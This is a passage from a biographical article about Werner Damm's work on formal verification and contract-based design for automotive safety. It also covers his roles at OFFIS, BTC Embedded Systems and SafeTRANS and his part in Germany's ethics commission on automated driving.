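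A rule for an automated car might have three pictures. The first shows another car slightly ahead in the next lane. The second shows that car in the automated car's own lane, less than 20 metres ahead. The third shows the gap at more than 30 metres, with a limit of four seconds between the second and third pictures. If the first two are the opening part of a universal chart, the automated car must widen the gap in time whenever another car cuts in like this. The pictures leave out the weather, the colour of the cars and the traffic behind, so the rule applies whatever these are, and one chart covers infinitely many drives.

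The TSC2CARLA toolchain (2025) links the charts to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A simulator requires exact positions and speeds, so a person or program has to pick individual drives from the infinitely many that a chart allows. Unlike a proof, the simulations cover only the chosen drives, but they can include a car's complete driving software, which is usually far too large for a model checker.

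### Contracts between components

Cars contain parts from many suppliers, and a supplier may not want to show its designs to the carmaker, let alone a competitor. Even if every supplier shared its designs, a model of the whole car would be too big to check. Damm worked on a way around both problems with Albert Benveniste of the French research institute INRIA, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli of the University of California, Berkeley, and others. Their publications include the 2012 article "Taming Dr. Frankenstein" and *Contracts for System Design* (2018), which fills 277 pages of a journal.

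In contract-based design, each component comes with a statement of what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Let A be the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds, G the set in which the guarantee holds, and M the set of behaviours that the component allows. The component fulfils its contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

which means that whenever the assumption holds, so does the guarantee.

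Suppose a car must send a brake command within 50 milliseconds of measuring an obstacle. One supplier makes the sensor and another the controller:

- the sensor guarantees that its data arrive within 15 ms of the measurement;
- the controller assumes that data arrive within 20 ms, and guarantees a command within 30 ms after that.

Since 15 is less than 20, the sensor's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption. The command therefore comes within 15 + 30 = 45 ms, which meets the limit. The carmaker can work this out without seeing inside either component, if each supplier has verified its own. It can also buy a cheaper sensor that takes up to 20 ms, because 20 + 30 = 50 ms still meets the limit, and the controller's supplier need not repeat any proof.

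Suppose that electrical interference forces the sensor to send its data twice, and they arrive after 25 ms. The controller's guarantee covers only data that arrive within 20 ms, so we can't add 25 and 30 and conclude that the command will be 5 ms late. The controller might throw away late data and wait for the next measurement, or brake according to an old one, and still fulfil its contract. The proof for the controller remains correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the car. To prevent this, the sensor's contract would have to state how much interference the sensor can tolerate, and someone would have to measure the interference in a real car.

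The STATEMATE environment already contained part of this idea. Engineers could state assumptions about a component's surroundings, prove requirements for each component separately, and combine the results into a requirement for the whole system. The later work turned this into a general theory that does not depend on one design tool.

### BTC Embedded Systems

Like I-Logix, OSC – Embedded Systems, an Oldenburg company where Brockmeyer worked, sold the Oldenburg tools. By 2005 it offered a model checker for STATEMATE and another for Simulink, a widely used design program. DocuPortal's *OSC*, a press release from one of OSC's software suppliers, claimed that the checker could check complex controllers completely for errors, which overstates what any check of a model can show.

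OSC was probably an earlier name of BTC Embedded Systems, which is also based in Oldenburg and works in the same field. OFFIS's *Spin-offs* lists BTC as a spin-off of the institute and dates it to 2002. BTC itself gives 1999 in the German Pavilion's *BTC Embedded Systems AG*, an exhibitor page for a 2026 electronics fair, and says that its founders wanted to bring mathematical verification out of its "academic hiding place".

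Damm's biography at OFFIS lists him as deputy chairman of BTC's supervisory board, which in a German company appoints and oversees the managers but does not run the business. It does not describe him as a founder. The position gave him an interest in the commercial success of this type of tool, which is relevant to his later accounts of its benefits. Most of the trials in the table, however, date from 2000 or earlier.

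BTC now has offices in Europe, Asia and the United States and more than 200 employees, according to the *Members Profile* of ASAM, an association for standards in car development. The company presents itself mainly as a supplier of automated tests, with verification second. BTC's parent group says the inspection company TÜV Süd has certified the products under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, and that BTC has begun to apply its methods to automated cars.

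## OFFIS, SafeTRANS, public advice and honours

Trials on industrial designs need companies willing to share them. Damm ran the transport division of OFFIS and chaired SafeTRANS, two Oldenburg organisations that brought researchers and companies together. SafeTRANS members discussed what to investigate next. Damm also sat on expert groups that advised the German government and the European Commission.

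### The transport division of OFFIS

OFFIS opened in January 1992 as an institute attached to the University of Oldenburg. Its first chairs were Volker Claus, Wolfgang Kowalk and Hans-Jürgen Appelrath, according to the university's *Throwback*. Damm had joined the board by February 2004, when the preface to OFFIS's *Jahresbericht 2003* (2004) referred to him as a member. At the end of 2008 he was first vice chairman of a three-man board under Wolfgang Nebel.

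Damm set up the transport division that year and led it. OFFIS's *Jahresbericht 2008* (2008) explains that the institute reorganised itself around three industries (energy, health and transport) because its partners, mostly companies, had shown that knowledge of an industry was becoming more important. The state of Lower Saxony had also raised the institute's basic grant by one million euros. One of the transport division's first large projects was CESAR, in which aerospace, car and railway companies worked on shared methods for developing safety-critical systems.

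Damm left the OFFIS board on 26 June 2018, but OFFIS's *Jahresbericht 2018* (2018) still lists him on the division's separate executive board and as scientific director of several projects. By then the division had six research groups, whose work ranged from transistors to networks of vehicles.

Two of Damm's projects, ARAMiS II and ASSUME, dealt with multi-core processors, which run several programs at once on separate cores. If engineers have shown that a braking program finishes within 5 milliseconds on its own chip, that limit may not hold on a multi-core processor, because the program may have to wait while a program on another core uses the shared memory. In ASSUME, OFFIS worked on moving existing programs to such processors safely. The project's partners included Daimler, Bosch, Scania and BTC Embedded Systems. Damm has served on BTC's supervisory board.

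In the same annual report, OFFIS recommended virtual test fields as cheaper and "more complete than real tests". They can cover more situations without injuring anyone, but they leave out any condition the programmers didn't think to add, such as winter ice on a level crossing.

The division no longer belongs to OFFIS. At the end of 2019 the Bundestag, the German parliament, decided to turn it into an institute of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), a large public research organisation that also works on road and rail transport. The change took effect on 1 January 2022. According to OFFIS, about 80 employees moved to the new institute, along with all the current projects and equipment, and Axel Hahn became its director. The institute receives a basic grant of eight million euros a year from the federal government and Lower Saxony. By comparison, the whole of OFFIS received 4.79 million from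 the state in 2020.

OFFIS's *Jahresbericht 2020* (2020) thanks Damm as a long-standing board member and the division's spokesman. Institutes usually thank people who leave, so the transfer is better evidence of the division's standing. But it reflects on the division as a whole, and Hahn was largely responsible for arranging it.

### SafeTRANS

SafeTRANS existed by January 2007. In *Starkes Bündnis für Sicherheit im Straßenverkehr* (2007), a University of Oldenburg press release about two new grants, Damm attributed its founding to closer cooperation among OFFIS, DLR, several leading companies and the university's research centre for safety-critical systems, which he directed. He argued that only such a mixed group could develop the ideas needed to keep transport safe as traffic and technical complexity grew.

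In *SafeTRANS*, the association's managing director, Jürgen Niehaus (2017), lists vehicle manufacturers, suppliers, tool vendors, operators, research institutes and universities as members. They cooperate on "pre-competitive" research, which rival companies can share because it is not yet close to becoming a product. SafeTRANS organises round tables and working groups, writes roadmaps and helps members start joint projects. It was also a founding member of EICOSE, a European network for engineering safety-critical systems, and Damm sat on the network's steering board.

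The association is small. In 2025 it collected between 70,000 and 80,000 euros in fees from about 25 members, or roughly 3,000 euros each. The projects its members start are much larger. Niehaus puts the total effort in CESAR at 60 million euros.

Deutscher Bundestag's *SafeTRANS e.V* (2023), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, describes how SafeTRANS works. The association helps its members agree on research strategies, combines these in roadmaps, and places the priority topics in German and European funding programmes. It then helps members form consortia and prepare applications. Members can therefore influence which topics governments fund and then apply for that funding.

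In 2017 Damm and Peter Heidl published the recommendations of a SafeTRANS working group on the testing, safety and development of highly automated systems. Damm also co-directed a group on resilient and learning systems, and his OFFIS biography credits him with major contributions to its position paper on the safety, security and certification of "future man-machine-systems". Even if the gaps such a group identifies are real, its members' agreement is weak evidence that those gaps deserve public money more than other problems do, because the members stand to receive some of that money.

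A proof or a series of tests applies to the version examined. If a car's software changes after approval, through an update or learning, engineers have to work out which parts of the evidence still hold. With contracts between components, they may only have to recheck the changed component, as long as it still meets its contract. If it has learned behaviour that its contract does not cover, they also have to re-examine the components that depend on it.

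Damm was still chairman of SafeTRANS on 7 June 2023, representing the University of Oldenburg. Martin Fränzle held the post by 3 June 2026, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *SafeTRANS e.V* (2026). The change probably came some time before then, because SafeTRANS's *About us* lists Fränzle as chairman with Martin Rothfelder of Siemens as his first deputy, and another Siemens representative had replaced Rothfelder by June 2026. It is unclear when Damm first became chairman.

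### Roadmaps and expert groups

Much of Damm's public advice took the form of research agendas. He chaired the steering committee of the National Roadmap for Embedded Systems, which appeared in December 2009. His six co-authors included Manfred Broy and Peter Liggesmeyer, and Liggesmeyer later sat on the steering board of SafeTRANS. The roadmap also appeared in 2010 as a 70-page chapter in a book that Broy edited.

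| Body or document | Damm's role |
|---|---|
| National Roadmap for Embedded Systems (2009) | chairman of the steering committee |
| Roadmap for embedded systems in the car industry, 2015–2030 | chairman of the steering committee |
| Studies of automated and cooperative road traffic by acatech, the German engineering academy | member of the steering group |
| Federal government's High-Tech Forum, group on autonomous road and rail systems | member |
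| ARTEMIS, a European programme for embedded systems, group on tool platforms | member |
| European Commission's evaluation of ARTEMIS and two related electronics programmes, ENIAC and ECSEL | expert, from 2017 |
| Evaluation of DLR for the Helmholtz Association, to which DLR belongs | expert |

Damm contributed to acatech's agenda for cyber-physical systems and to the roadmap for "Industrie 4.0", the German programme for networked factories. SafeTRANS published the car industry's roadmap with the German car manufacturers' association and the German computer science society.

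The two evaluations in the table also raise a question about Damm's independence. CESAR was an ARTEMIS project, so Damm helped to judge a programme that had supported his division at OFFIS. DLR was a fellow member of SafeTRANS. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a specialised field, where most people who understand a programme well have worked in it or with it. They are a reason to include evaluators from outside the field as well, though they do not show that his judgements were wrong.

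### The ethics commission on automated driving

In November 2016 Damm became involved in a commission that the German transport minister had set up to write ethical rules for automated driving. His OFFIS biography describes him as a member of the commission in one place and of its working group 5 in another. The second description is probably accurate. The interviewer in *When machines decide*, a 2017 University of Oldenburg interview with Damm and Fränzle, also introduces him as a member of a working group.

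Damm explained that automated cars need such rules because the manufacturer has to program the car's behaviour in an emergency beforehand, whereas a human driver decides what to do at the time and takes responsibility for it. His group discussed how to make the car's decisions easy to understand and how to ensure that they match values that society accepts, which are both questions about what the specification should require.

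One of the two findings he reported was that human life deserves more protection than property. Engineers can turn this into a requirement fairly directly. If a collision is unavoidable, the car should hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian. The car can meet this requirement only if its sensors reliably tell the two apart.

The other finding concerns a car that cannot avoid hitting either a group of two people or a group of five. Damm said the commission had clearly rejected weighing lives against each other. It compared the case to a ruling of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on hijacked aircraft, under which the state may not sacrifice the passengers to save more people on the ground.

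The commission's published rules forbid offsetting victims against one another, but his summary leaves out their qualification that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Braking earlier is an easy case because it lowers the number of victims without selecting them, but steering is harder. Suppose a car must hit either a group of two or a group of five, and each is equally likely to be straight ahead. A car that always stays in its lane hits 3.5 people on average, and one that always steers towards the smaller group hits two. Anyone who does not know in advance which group they will be in is safer with the second car. But in half of these emergencies that car turns towards two people who were in no danger, which is close to what the court prohibited. If anything, turning towards them is harder to defend, because the passengers of a hijacked aircraft may be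 about to die anyway.

Damm also raised the problem of liability. An automated car may rely on data from the vehicle in front and on maps from the internet. If that vehicle has misjudged the road, or someone has tampered with the maps or the radio link, the car can make a fatal decision even if its own manufacturer did everything correctly. He described the legal situation as complex and did not say who should be liable.

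He was more definite about public acceptance. He thought the new technology makes sense only if it serves people and they accept it, and that their acceptance depends heavily on whether they can build trust by "remaining selectively in the loop". Fränzle said, for example, that a driver whose car steers itself only on the motorway can try the system out and keep their own driving skills, but that people would have far greater reservations about a car that takes their children to music school alone.

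This is a plausible account of how trust develops, but people may trust an unsafe car that has so far avoided accidents by luck. Keeping a person partly in control also makes safety harder to prove. Fränzle said in the same interview that engineers were used to models that were perfect blueprints of their products, but a model that has to include a human being cannot be perfect.

### Research on people and machines

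A contract is harder to write for a driver than for a sensor. A supplier can guarantee that a sensor responds within 15 milliseconds and verify it, but a driver cannot guarantee any response time. If an automated car gives ten seconds' warning before handing over control, an alert driver may take four seconds to respond and a sleeping one 20. The car therefore has to estimate the driver's state or be able to stop safely without help.

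Damm's group had worked on related questions since at least 2007, when Lower Saxony's science ministry gave an initial 1.4 million euros to a project called IMoST. Computer scientists, electrical engineers and psychologists mathematically analysed how drivers interact with assistance systems. These systems may prepare the brakes before the driver reacts, recommend a manoeuvre, or block a dangerous one. They have to suit each driver's style without distracting the driver from the road.

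The five-million-euro centre for socio-technical systems continued this work on a larger scale, for ships, trains and aircraft as well as cars. OFFIS, DLR and SafeTRANS were partners. DLR contributed a test platform for traffic and SafeTRANS provided its contacts in industry, so that researchers could try systems under real conditions. The centre also had a college for young scientists. The University of Oldenburg's *Principal Investigators* lists Damm as director and Hans Colonius, a cognitive psychologist, among the leading researchers.

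The human-centred design group in Damm's division at OFFIS developed a way to tailor training for pilots who switch to a new type of aircraft. These pilots normally all get the same training, whether they have flown a similar aircraft or a very different one. With Lufthansa's training company and another partner, the group made one model of how a pilot flies the familiar aircraft and another for the new one. A program compares the two models and produces a training plan for that pilot. By the time of the 2018 annual report, an OFFIS spin-off was developing the method into a product and had begun a commercial trial. OFFIS reported encouraging first reactions from customers, which suggests demand but is not evidence that the pilots fly more safely.

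In 2019 Damm, Fränzle and colleagues published a conference paper on controlling automated cars in mixed traffic using models of the driver and neurophysiological sensors, which measure activity in the nervous system. By then Damm was director of the centre for human cyber-physical systems. The series of articles from 2024, which he wrote with Fränzle, Janos Sztipanovits and others, presents a reference architecture for such systems, which is a common template for describing their parts, including people, and how those parts interact. The template can help researchers from different disciplines notice what their models leave out, but someone still has to show that a particular system built to it is safe.

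### Honours

Besides the prize for his dissertation, Damm's main scientific honour is membership of acatech, which is a sign of standing among engineers and scientists across Germany, not only in his own field. The academy had around 400 members when Nebel later became the third to join from Oldenburg, after Appelrath and Damm, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Wolfgang Nebel new acatech member*.

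Damm and Holger Hermanns edited the 2007 proceedings of Computer Aided Verification, a leading conference in the field. He was general chair of CPS Week, a group of conferences on cyber-physical systems, in Berlin in 2014. He also served on the editorial board of a journal on formal methods.

OFFIS made Damm an honorary member in 2021, while the transport division was preparing to leave. OFFIS's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022) lists nine honorary members, including a former president of the university and two politicians. The book of essays in honour of his 71st birthday in 2023 came out in October 2025.
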